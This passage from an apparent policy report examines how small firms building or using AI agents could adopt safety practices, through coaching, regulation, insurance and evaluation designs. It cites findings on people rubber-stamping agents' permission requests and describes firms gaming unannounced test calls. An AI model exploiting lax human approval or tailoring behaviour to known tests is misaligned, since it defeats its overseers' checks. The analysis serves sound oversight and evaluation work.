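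One of the companies has an agent that books appointments for vets and can open all 12,000 customer records. The programmer limits a copy of the agent to the record of whoever is calling, and replays 100 of last week's calls. Ninety-three have the same result as before. The other seven fail because the caller is asking about a pet registered under a partner's name. The company decides to pass such calls to a person, tries this with one vet for a day, and then extends it to the rest. At the next meeting, a company that answers phones for dentists recognises the problem from parents calling about their children, and copies the solution.

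The standard format would take too much staff time for companies this small. Sending three people to three two-day meetings takes 18 working days, and a five-person company would lose more than half its staff during each meeting. NIATx 200 suggests spending most of the money on a coach for each company and keeping the meetings short. At that trial's prices, which are more than 15 years old, coaching 20 companies would cost about $58,000 and the full combination about $159,000.

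The stroke hospitals' experience suggests further changes. Software could collect the figures automatically, since busy teams don't send reports. Each company could see its own result and the group's average, but not the other companies' names. Direct competitors could join different groups, and every company could agree to bring one script or test case to each meeting, which would make free-riding harder. A third of the trusts in the hip and knee trial dropped out before it began, so a programme that wants 20 companies should probably recruit 30.

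Companies tend to gradually restore permissions as they add features, so the gains might not outlast the nine months. NIHR reports that only eight of 64 studies kept measuring for at least six months, and improvements lasted in all eight. Some collaboratives avoid the problem by continuing indefinitely. McGowan, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?*, studied a programme in Michigan that has sustained improvements across several medical specialties over a long period. A start-up might not stay in a group for years, but it could automate a permissions check before every release, which would continue after the group stops meeting.

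## Pressure from laws, customers and insurers

A coach, a collaborative or a free testing tool helps only companies willing to spend staff time on safety. Turning down that help may be cheaper for a company when most of the harm falls on other people.

Suppose a small company sells an AI receptionist to clinics, and regular testing would cost £8,000 a year in staff time. Testing would prevent £30,000 of expected harm a year, but £27,000 of that would fall on patients and only £3,000 on the company, through lost clients and time spent on complaints. The company would lose £5,000 a year by testing, although it and the patients together would gain £22,000. If a free adviser brought the cost down to £5,000, the company would still lose £2,000 a year by testing.

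Laws, insurers and customers can each change this calculation. If the law sets a fine of £60,000 for not testing and the chance of getting caught is 2% a year, testing saves the company an average of £1,200 a year. If its insurer charges £1,500 less to companies that test, the company saves that as well. Neither saving is enough alone, but with both of them and the adviser, testing costs £5,000 and is worth £5,700, so the company tests. A large customer could be enough without the others. If a group of clinics worth £10,000 a year in profit won't sign without test results, the company will test even if it has to pay the full £8,000.

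These numbers are invented, but they show why help and pressure may work better together. The American health-records programme, which combined advisers with large payments to doctors, may be an example.

### State laws for the largest developers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but the laws' main duties don't apply to small companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are covered developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks.

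New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

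A five-person company that builds on someone else's model will fall far below these thresholds. That seems reasonable for dangers such as help with biological weapons, which are mainly the responsibility of the company that trained the model. Small builders may also benefit indirectly, because they can read an audit or a published framework when they choose a supplier. But the three laws' main duties would not require anyone to check whether an AI receptionist recognises a heart attack.

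### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act binds deployers as well as "providers", who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. It covers providers outside Europe if they place their systems on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A firm's duties depend mostly on what the system is for. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists employment decisions, education, credit, insurance and biometrics among the "high-risk" uses. A two-person start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and its duties include risk management, technical documentation and a quality-management system. Under Article 26 of the Act, a small employer that uses the software will have to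 follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

An AI receptionist is a borderline case. If a family doctor in Dublin used one only to book appointments, it probably wouldn't be high-risk. But the Act counts emergency patient triage as high-risk, so software that decides which callers need urgent help might be. In either case, the provider has had to make sure since 2 August 2026 that callers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty could make a real difference, since the documentation for most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index doesn't mention telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

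### The new timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The main dates are now:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first banned uses, and a duty to train staff in using AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
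| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The last two sets of duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more of a burden than expected. The lack of standards is probably hardest on small firms. They need standards to explain what the Act means by an appropriate level of accuracy, because they can't pay lawyers and engineers to work it out as a large company can.

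A high-risk product that is already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use it, though, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway. The exemption spares small builders from redoing old work, but it gives them a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the product safer. How long products stay exempt may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, because suppliers release new models every few months.

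### Relief for small firms

The Act treats a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. The amendments extend several concessions to "small mid-caps". According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, these have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. Some of the relief meant for small firms, such as five-person start-ups, will therefore also go to companies with 500 employees.

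Firms in both groups can describe a high-risk system on a simplified form, and the bodies that assess products must accept it. The amendments also let small and medium-sized firms meet parts of the quality-management requirement in a simpler way, which only microenterprises could do before. This concession excludes firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises, so a start-up partly owned by a large corporation may not qualify.

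Fines are also lower for small companies. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms and small mid-caps, it is whichever is lower. A builder with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000. A fine of that size would hurt the company, but the threat of it is a weak deterrent if the authorities rarely inspect companies this small.

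The training duty has become easier to meet. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union says the original duty was an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. A Dublin clinic might now comply by giving its receptionists a short course suited to their work, even if they still can't spot a badly recorded symptom afterwards.

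Small builders may gain more from a change to their suppliers' duties. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, such as a start-up that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The amendments specify that the original provider must then, where relevant, share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the start-up technical access for testing. The start-up could ask whether the chatbot is known to rate applicants with foreign names lower, which would be expensive for it to find out by itself.

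However, the original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. The supplier of a commercial model can't opt out of that rule in this way, and breaking either rule can now lead to a fine. But a five-person company will have little say over what a frontier lab writes in the agreement.

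### Sandboxes and innovation hubs

The Act also offers help, mainly through regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, before putting it on the market. The company and the regulator first agree on a plan, which may include trials with real users.

Suppose the start-up with the hiring software joins one. It might run the software on 500 old applications and compare the results with the choices of experienced recruiters. If the software often rejects people who took time off to raise children, the regulator can point out the problem before anyone loses a job. The start-up could then correct the software and try it with one employer, whose staff still read every application. As long as the start-up follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities won't fine it under the Act, but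 it remains liable for damage to other people.

Sandboxes could also help firms that don't take part. Article 57 of the Act, which sets them up, lists sharing best practices among their aims and lets the authorities publish a report on each trial if the company agrees. A published report on the hiring software could show other builders which tests to run. But companies have the least reason to agree to publication when others could learn the most from their failures.

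Every EU member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned, though several countries can share one. If there were 27 sandboxes and each took 20 companies a year, they would help 540 companies a year. They are better suited to working out difficult cases than to teaching thousands of firms how to write test calls.

The EU's AI Office may also open its own sandbox, with priority for small firms and small mid-caps. It would cover systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Most small developers sell products built on another company's model, so they would normally have to use a national sandbox instead.

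European Digital Innovation Hubs are more relevant to deployers. These regional centres, funded by the EU and national governments, let firms try out technology before paying for it, and offer training and help finding finance. A clinic with no product of its own has little to test in a sandbox, but it could ask a hub for help comparing two AI receptionists. The hubs exist to get firms to use digital technology, though, so a clinic may find it easier to get help installing one than deciding whether it is safe.

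### Britain's argument over who should be responsible

Britain has no comparable law. In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the government believes "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That leaves a clinic's AI receptionist largely to health regulators, who already ask both the builder and the clinic to assess the risks.

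The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This is a good principle, but the developer isn't always the one best able to do so. A clinic can't repair the speech recognition, but it is the best judge of which patients should go straight through to a person.

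Another parliamentary committee wants new laws aimed mainly at the most powerful models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. One is that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, has no legal right to see them before release. Britain also has no requirement to report incidents, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

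Most of these changes would affect small firms only through the models they use. Stronger safeguards before companies release model weights might leave small developers with fewer open models to choose from, or with safer ones. Requiring independent checks might also expand the market for AI testing, a service the committee hopes Britain can export. Small developers that can afford a tester could then find one more easily.

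The committee suggests a statutory duty on "AI developers" to prevent harm. This could affect small firms directly, since the committee's summary mentions no minimum size. If Parliament applied the duty only to companies that train large models, almost every small firm would be exempt. If "developer" included anyone who builds a product on a model, a five-person company selling an AI receptionist would have a legal duty to prevent harm to callers, while the clinics using it might not. The committee also calls for better liability and redress, which could affect clinics too, depending on whom an injured patient could sue.

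### How a customer's question travels

A large customer can demand safety work that no law requires. Suppose a hospital group sends an 80-question questionnaire to a company that builds AI receptionists, and one question is how often the software understands callers with speech difficulties. The company doesn't know, so it spends a week testing, finds that the software misunderstands most of these callers, and asks its speech-recognition supplier what can be done. The supplier could lose the company's business if it doesn't help.

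A family doctors' clinic with eight staff could not start this process alone, but it gets the improved product if it buys from the same builder as a large customer. The pressure weakens further up the supply chain because a frontier lab is unlikely to run new tests for a builder that accounts for a tiny fraction of its sales. The lab will probably send a link to its standard safety documents instead.

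England's health service uses such a questionnaire, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. In the 2021 version, the health service asked suppliers for evidence of their clinical safety work and for a Cyber Essentials certificate, among other things.

Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014, is a useful precedent because it was designed with small firms in mind. It requires five basic protections, such as installing security updates promptly and limiting who has administrator access. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire and an outside body checks the answers. For the "Plus" version, an assessor also tests the firm's computers. Firms need a certificate to win some government contracts.

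The protections seem well chosen. Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, tested them against 200 known weaknesses on networks modelled on those of real small firms, and found that they fully or partly dealt with nearly all the weaknesses. The government also says that organisations with the certificate make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure is much weaker evidence, because firms that get a certificate are probably more careful in other ways.

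The scheme has been less successful at reaching firms. In the government's 2024 survey of cyber security breaches, ten years after the scheme's launch, only about 3% of businesses said they followed Cyber Essentials. Pressure from customers mostly affects firms that sell to demanding buyers. A hairdresser who never bids for government work has little reason to get a certificate if customers don't ask for one.

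### AI certificates and insurance

Certifying that a company has tested its AI receptionist well enough is much harder than checking whether a laptop has the latest security updates, so AI certificates tend to cover how a company manages its work. The best-known standard for these certificates is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. A company certified under it has a system for identifying AI risks, assigning responsibility and reviewing its own performance. An auditor can confirm that the company holds a risk meeting every quarter without testing how its AI receptionist responds to a caller with chest pain.

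A newer standard, AIUC-1, comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, with repeated technical tests and insurance for companies that pass. The insurer has a good reason to make the tests realistic, because it pays when an agent it has approved causes a loss. But it pays only if someone makes a claim, and a patient who abandons a call and goes without treatment probably never will.

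Insurers can also create pressure by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If a developer's insurer adopts one, the developer may have to buy separate cover or carry the risk itself. Either would make it think harder about what its product could do, but only if it reads the renewal documents. A small deployer might easily miss the change and believe it is still covered.

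Separate insurance for AI can require a test. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot that gives correct information 95% of the time at first and later falls to 85%. A claim for such a fall is possible only if someone measured the chatbot's initial accuracy. A builder that had never tested its chatbot would have to test it to get the insurance, and would then have a baseline for monitoring.

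A company may find it cheaper to satisfy any of these demands with paperwork alone. In the invented example at the start, the group of clinics was worth £10,000 a year to the company and testing cost £8,000. Testing also saves the company £3,000 by avoiding harm, so it ends up £5,000 ahead if it tests. If the clinics accept a certificate that costs £500 and requires no testing, the company ends up £9,500 ahead by buying the certificate. The clinics' demand then costs the company £500 without protecting anyone. The clinics could avoid this by asking for the test calls and recordings of the results, and by replaying a few of the calls themselves.

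### Advice from someone who can't fine you

The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to seek advice, but not from someone who might report the company. Some regulators therefore separate advisers from inspectors.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety in the United States, funds free and confidential visits to small and medium-sized businesses. Consultants from state agencies and universities look for hazards and suggest how to remove them. They can't issue fines, and they don't normally pass their findings to inspectors. In return, the employer has to commit in advance to correcting any serious hazard by an agreed date. If it refuses to correct one, the consultant can refer the case to the inspectors.

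A similar bargain could suit small AI companies. If a consultant found that an AI receptionist had marked a call about chest pain as routine, the builder might get two weeks to fix the fault and would have to send such calls to a person in the meantime. The consultant would keep the fault confidential unless the builder did nothing about it.

The evidence that such visits reduce harm is weaker than the evidence for inspections. Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003), in *Workplace Health and Safety Regulations*, studied injury claims in Washington State. At fixed workplaces such as factories, claims fell by 22.5% after an inspection, compared with 7% at workplaces that had no visit. They found no greater fall after consultations than at workplaces without visits. But employers ask for consultations, and some probably do so when they already know they have a problem, so this result doesn't show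 that consultations are useless.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that had also been eligible for inspection. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the study found no sign of job losses. It covered dangerous industries, where an inspector can see hazards such as a missing guard on a saw, whereas an inspector of AI products would need to know which calls to try to find a problem.

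These results make it risky to offer advice in place of inspections. Without inspections, an employer has less reason to ask for a consultant, and a consultant who finds a hazard has nobody to refer it to. A small AI programme would probably need both consultants and inspectors, even if the inspectors visited only a few companies a year.

### Whether to exempt small firms

The best argument for exemptions is that many compliance costs don't shrink with the firm. If documentation and audits cost €100,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company earning €1 million and 0.02% for one earning €500 million. Some start-ups would give up, including ones with safer products than the large companies they hoped to replace. Customers would then have fewer suppliers, and those suppliers would have less reason to improve.

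A software company's size is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A five-person company could supply an AI receptionist to 500 clinics with 8,000 patients each, or four million people in total. An exemption based on staff numbers or revenue would deny those patients the protection that the law gives to customers of a larger competitor. The EU's approach of setting duties by use seems better in this respect, since it covers a small company whose software ranks job applicants but not a large one whose software only suggests recipes.

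Duties also create demand for the other channels. A founder who has to document her tests by December 2027 is more likely to open a guide, let an adviser in or join a collaborative. But she may look for the quickest way to fill in the form. The EU's simplified paperwork makes complying easier, but depending on what the form requires, it could also make it easier to comply without learning anything. Any chatbot could write a paragraph in response to "Describe your testing process". "Attach your last 40 test calls, and say which ones failed and what you changed" takes no longer to read, but is much harder to answer without having done the work.

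## Finding out whether adoption made anything safer

Even 40 genuine test calls don't show that fewer patients come to harm. A programme that helps small firms with AI safety can measure participation (how many firms took part), adoption (how many took up the practice), fidelity (how faithfully they follow it) and harm avoided (how much harm the programme prevented). Participation and adoption are the easiest to report because organisers can measure them with a sign-in sheet and a short survey.

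### One company's payments

Suppose a building-supplies company with 12 staff uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. After three workshops on AI safety, the company sets the agent to get the office manager's approval before it pays anyone. She is supposed to compare the bank details on each payment with the supplier's file, but on Friday afternoons she has 60 payments to approve and spends about four seconds on each. One Friday the agent prepares a £14,000 payment for a fraudster's invoice, which looks like a regular supplier's but has a new account number, and she approves it with the rest.

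| What the programme counts | This company's result |
|---|---|
| Participation | Went to all three workshops |
| Adoption | Switched on approval for every payment |
| Fidelity | Checked the bank details on none of the 60 payments |
| Harm avoided | None, since the fraudster got £14,000 |

A survey of workshop participants would count this company as a success. If no fraudster had written to it that year, it would also have had a clean record, even though its approvals would have been just as careless.

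Programmers who use AI agents behave much like this manager. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to Hyrax, a software vendor, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which stopped 89%, and a payment is easier to understand than a line of code. Even so, the manager probably gives her sixtieth payment less attention than her first.

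Some approval requests also leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used a redesigned display found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Asking the office manager how confident she feels would therefore be a poor way to measure fidelity.

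Surgeons have a similar problem with safety checklists. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the form in the patient's notes 93% of the time, but only 22% of checklists were complete. It also cites a study by Van Klei and colleagues, in which the odds of death were less than half as high when staff completed the checklist (odds ratio 0.44), but no lower when they left it incomplete (1.09). Staff may skip items in the most urgent emergencies, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the checklist. Even a complete form can be inaccurate, as several hospital staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said that colleagues marked the review as complete when it wasn't.

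### Clinics that couldn't produce the figures

To measure anything beyond adoption, a programme needs records, and small organisations often lack usable ones. EvidenceNOW, which sent advisers to small American clinics, had this problem early on. Knierim, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Primary Care Practices’ Ability to Report Electronic Clinical Quality Measures*, followed 211 of its clinics in Colorado and New Mexico. The median clinic took 8.2 months to report its first baseline figure, and the advisers' support lasted nine months. About half the clinics therefore had no baseline until the support was nearly over, or later.

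*Practice Facilitator Strategies for Addressing Electronic Health Record Data Challenges* (Hemler, Hall and colleagues, 2018) describes what the advisers did in the meantime. If a clinic had no figures, the advisers worked on problems the staff already wanted to fix, or borrowed a rough benchmark such as the county's smoking rate. Other clinics had partial figures. One could list the patients whose last blood pressure reading was high but couldn't run its own reports, so it set out to reduce the number of patients on that list.

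Some figures were wrong. At one clinic, the lead doctor insisted that her team was already giving patients aspirin when it should. The adviser spent over an hour going through the patients who seemed to be missing aspirin and found only one who needed it. Staff at another clinic were surprised by their low score for advising smokers, then realised that they didn't know where to record the advice in the software.

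These methods let the clinics get on with the work, but they make a programme hard to evaluate. A list of patients with high blood pressure gets shorter when fewer patients visit, even if care hasn't improved, and a county's smoking rate can't show whether one clinic has improved. When Balasubramanian and colleagues evaluated EvidenceNOW, they left out 517 of the 1,795 clinics because their data were unreliable. Some had no figures from before or after the help, and others had too few patients. If the worst-organised clinics were the most likely to have bad data, the published averages describe the better-run ones.

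An adviser to a small AI company could use similar workarounds. If the company has no test results, it could start by listing the calls from last month that clinic staff had to correct. But an evaluator will want a proper baseline, so the company should start saving its logs before the adviser's first visit.

### Did more capable clinics give better care?

Some programmes instead measure capacity, meaning how well an organisation is set up to improve. Coleman, Krakauer and colleagues checked whether this was a good substitute in *Improving Quality Improvement Capacity and Clinical Performance in Small Primary Care Practices*. In EvidenceNOW's north-western region, 165 clinics scored themselves from 1 to 12 on 20 items, such as whether they used data to improve care. The average score started at 6.45 and rose by 1.44 points.

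Each extra point of capacity was associated with a 1.25 percentage point gain in the share of patients with controlled blood pressure (95% interval 0.41 to 2.09). Capacity had no clear relationship with aspirin or smoking care. Coleman and colleagues suggest that clinics can quickly raise those two figures by recording care more thoroughly, whereas controlling blood pressure takes a whole team. The clinics also worked on blood pressure more than on anything else.

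This modestly supports measuring capacity. The clinics scored themselves, there was no comparison group that went without help, and Coleman and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. An AI company could similarly improve its score for "has a process for reviewing transcripts" without catching any more missed heart attacks.

### How many firms a trial would need

The obvious solution is a randomised trial that counts actual harm, but it would have to be enormous. Trials usually aim for 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. If *p*₁ is the share of firms with some result in one group and *p*₂ the share in the other, each group needs roughly

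*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

firms, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Suppose that advisers are expected to raise adoption of a practice from 40% to 55%. Then *n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170 firms in each group.

Firms that share an adviser need the same correction as patients who share a clinic. If each adviser has ten firms and differences between advisers account for 5% of the variation, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many firms, or about 247 per group. This is slightly more than necessary, since the firms without help have no adviser in common. Larger caseloads increase the number of firms needed. In HealthyHearts NYC, the New York part of EvidenceNOW, 16 advisers served 261 clinics, according to *A practice facilitation-guided intervention in primary care settings*. At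 that ratio, about 16 firms per adviser, the trial would need about 300 firms per group.

A funder could perhaps afford that. But suppose the trial counts serious incidents instead, and the advisers halve the share of firms that have one each year, from 1% to 0.5%. The same formula then gives about 4,700 firms per group, or about 6,800 after the same adjustment of 1.45 for shared advisers, and the programme would need 680 advisers. Following the firms for five years would cut the unadjusted number to about 940, but by then many of the firms would have replaced their products or closed.

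So a trial of ordinary size can't show whether advisers prevent serious incidents, even if they prevent half of them. It needs to measure something that is closer to harm than adoption is but happens often enough to count.

### Fake invoices and unannounced calls

One such measure is an unannounced test of the live product. The owner of the building-supplies company could agree that, sometime in the next six months, an evaluator will send its agent 20 invoices with altered bank details. The office manager wouldn't know when. The evaluator would count how many she approved and return the money. To test an AI receptionist, the evaluator could arrange with someone at a clinic that no ambulance will come, then phone the clinic and describe heart attack symptoms as indigestion.

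The test should include requests that deserve approval, because a manager who rejected everything would catch every unsafe request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on how to display an agent's requests, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions. The experiment examined how they handled both unsafe and legitimate requests.

Since every firm gets a score, the trial can be much smaller. If firms' catch rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 10-point improvement takes 98 firms per group (2 × 7.84 × (25/10)²), or about 142 if each adviser has ten firms.

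A trial can average over many firms, but 40 calls are too few to show that a single product is safe. If the software mishandles 1% of urgent calls, it will still pass all 40 test calls about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). With 300 calls, the chance falls to about 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a clean result can be strong evidence if the test is large enough for the rate of harm. It calculates that, at a 1% rate, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm.

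Firms will try to game any score that affects their funding or sales. A builder could pass calls from the evaluator's phone number straight to a person, or add a rule for the word "indigestion" without fixing how the system responds to any other description of a heart attack. Evaluators can make this harder by changing the phone numbers, voices and wording each time. Advisers shouldn't see the test calls in advance, because they would be tempted to prepare firms for only those calls, especially if their pay depends on the results.

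Even a test run honestly may not predict harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that scores depended on how testers ran them. The benchmarks measured concrete kinds of harm reasonably well, but measured harms that depend on norms or context much less well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

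Testing the live product should help because it includes the clinic's own settings and staff. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and also concluded that tests need to be integrated with the places where people use AI. Getting raters to agree, another problem raised in the interviews, is still a problem in a live test. Two nurses may disagree about whether a call was urgent, so both should mark a sample of the calls separately, and the evaluator should publish how often they agreed.

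To find out whether the tests predict harm, someone has to keep the scores and check whether the firms that scored badly went on to have more incidents. Payments would be a good place to start, because a company usually notices when £14,000 is missing, while a patient's death is much harder to trace to a call that the software filed as routine.

### Helping every firm, in random order

A trade association may be reluctant to support a trial in which 142 firms get no help. It should be easier to persuade it to support a stepped-wedge trial, in which every firm gets help but some wait for it. HealthyHearts NYC is a good model because its participants were small clinics with few staff. Shelley, Ogedegbe and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the use of practice facilitation*, wanted 250 clinics and enrolled 290 in case some dropped out. They divided the clinics into four waves, starting three months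 apart, and gave each wave an adviser for a year.

| Months | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | waiting | waiting | waiting | waiting |
| 4–6 | help | waiting | waiting | waiting |
| 7–9 | help | help | waiting | waiting |
| 10–12 | help | help | help | waiting |
| 13–15 | help | help | help | help |

From month 4 to month 12, the researchers could compare clinics that had help with clinics still waiting in the same months, so a new law or software change would affect both groups. But wave 1's last three months of help were months 13 to 15, when no clinic was still waiting, so the researchers had to rely on a statistical model of how care would have changed without help to estimate the effect of a full year of it. An AI programme could avoid this by making the last wave of firms wait until the first has finished, if they will accept a wait of more than a year.

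HealthyHearts NYC largely avoided the missing baselines that affected other parts of EvidenceNOW. Software extracted the figures from the clinics' records every three months, including while they waited, so nobody had to remember to send a report. But a clinic could join only if it had used electronic records for at least a year and agreed to connect them. An AI programme that required working logs would likewise exclude some of the firms that most need help.

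The organisers also tracked whether the help arrived as planned. *Measuring implementation strategy fidelity in HealthyHearts NYC* reports that 94.2% of clinics got at least the required 13 visits, and that advisers spent an average of 26.3 hours at each clinic. Yet only smoking care clearly improved. If the organisers had counted only visits, the programme would have looked like an almost complete success. The visit records are still useful because they make it unlikely that missed visits alone explain the weak results in other areas.

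*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that delaying help purely to measure its effect is justified only if there is real doubt that it works. The design is also reasonable if the programme has to start in stages anyway. A stepped wedge trial of a new advisory service for AI companies would probably be justified on both grounds, since nobody knows whether the service would work and it couldn't visit every company at once.

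### What incident reports can add

Evaluators can test only for failures they have thought of, but incident reports can reveal others. Suppose a clinic reports that its AI receptionist hung up on a caller who had gone silent because she was having a stroke. Everyone else who builds AI receptionists could add a silent caller to their tests the next day, if someone passes the report on to them and it describes what happened in enough detail.

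The number of reports is a much worse guide to whether a programme is working. Suppose 1,000 firms have ten serious incidents a year between them and report two. Advisers then halve the incidents to five, but also teach firms to notice and report problems, so the firms report four. The number of reports has doubled even though harm has halved. Relying on reports would also require a much larger trial, even if the advisers had no effect on reporting. If firms in both groups reported only a fifth of their incidents, the trial would need about 23,500 firms per group instead of 4,700.

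Small firms probably report incidents less than large ones do. They may not notice an incident, especially if the system counts an abandoned call as answered. A five-person company has nobody whose job is to write reports, and the person who could do it is busy fixing the fault. It may also assume that the model's supplier is responsible and will report the problem. Small firms also have more to lose, since a builder with ten clients could lose half its income if five of them heard about the incident and left, while losing five clients might barely affect a large company. The law often doesn't require a report either. New York's 72-hour rule, for example, applies only to large frontier developers.

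A short form and a promise not to publish the company's name would encourage firms to report incidents. Firms would also have more reason to report if they got something useful back, such as a set of test calls based on similar incidents elsewhere.

A programme can also estimate how many failures firms leave out of their reports. An evaluator could read a random sample of a builder's transcripts and compare it with the builder's reports. If the sample contains ten calls in which urgent symptoms went into the ordinary queue, and the builder had reported two of them, the builder is probably reporting about a fifth of such failures. Repeating this each year would show whether a rise in reports came from more failures or from better reporting.

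## Which channel fits which safety practice

Most of the evidence on advisers, peers and collaboratives comes from farms and clinics. How well it applies to AI depends on how well proven a safety practice is, how fast it goes out of date, whether users can see it work, who bears the harm if it fails, and whether the people who could teach it are rivals.

### Where AI resembles farming and medicine

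EvidenceNOW's facilitators could point to large medical trials. Hardly any AI safety practice has that kind of support, but some need less of it. We don't need a trial to believe that taking away an agent's access works, but a written instruction to a model may not work, so researchers should test such instructions in a few firms before anyone pays to spread them to thousands.

Medical advice also tends to last longer. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* cites a study by Shekelle and colleagues in which 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and half were out of date after 5.8 years. Covid-19 is a closer match for AI, because the evidence kept changing. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations that their editors kept under constant review. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, but the median for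 treatments and other interventions was 354 days. About half of the advice on interventions would have changed before the end of a programme that spent six months training its advisers and seven making visits.

Advice on AI may go out of date even faster. The joint guidance on AI agents needed further advice within four months, and *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. But principles last longer than details. "Give an agent only the access it needs" will probably still be good advice in 2030, while a list of phrases for a filter to block may be useless within months. Advisers can teach the principles, but details like the list are better left to suppliers, who can update them for every customer at once.

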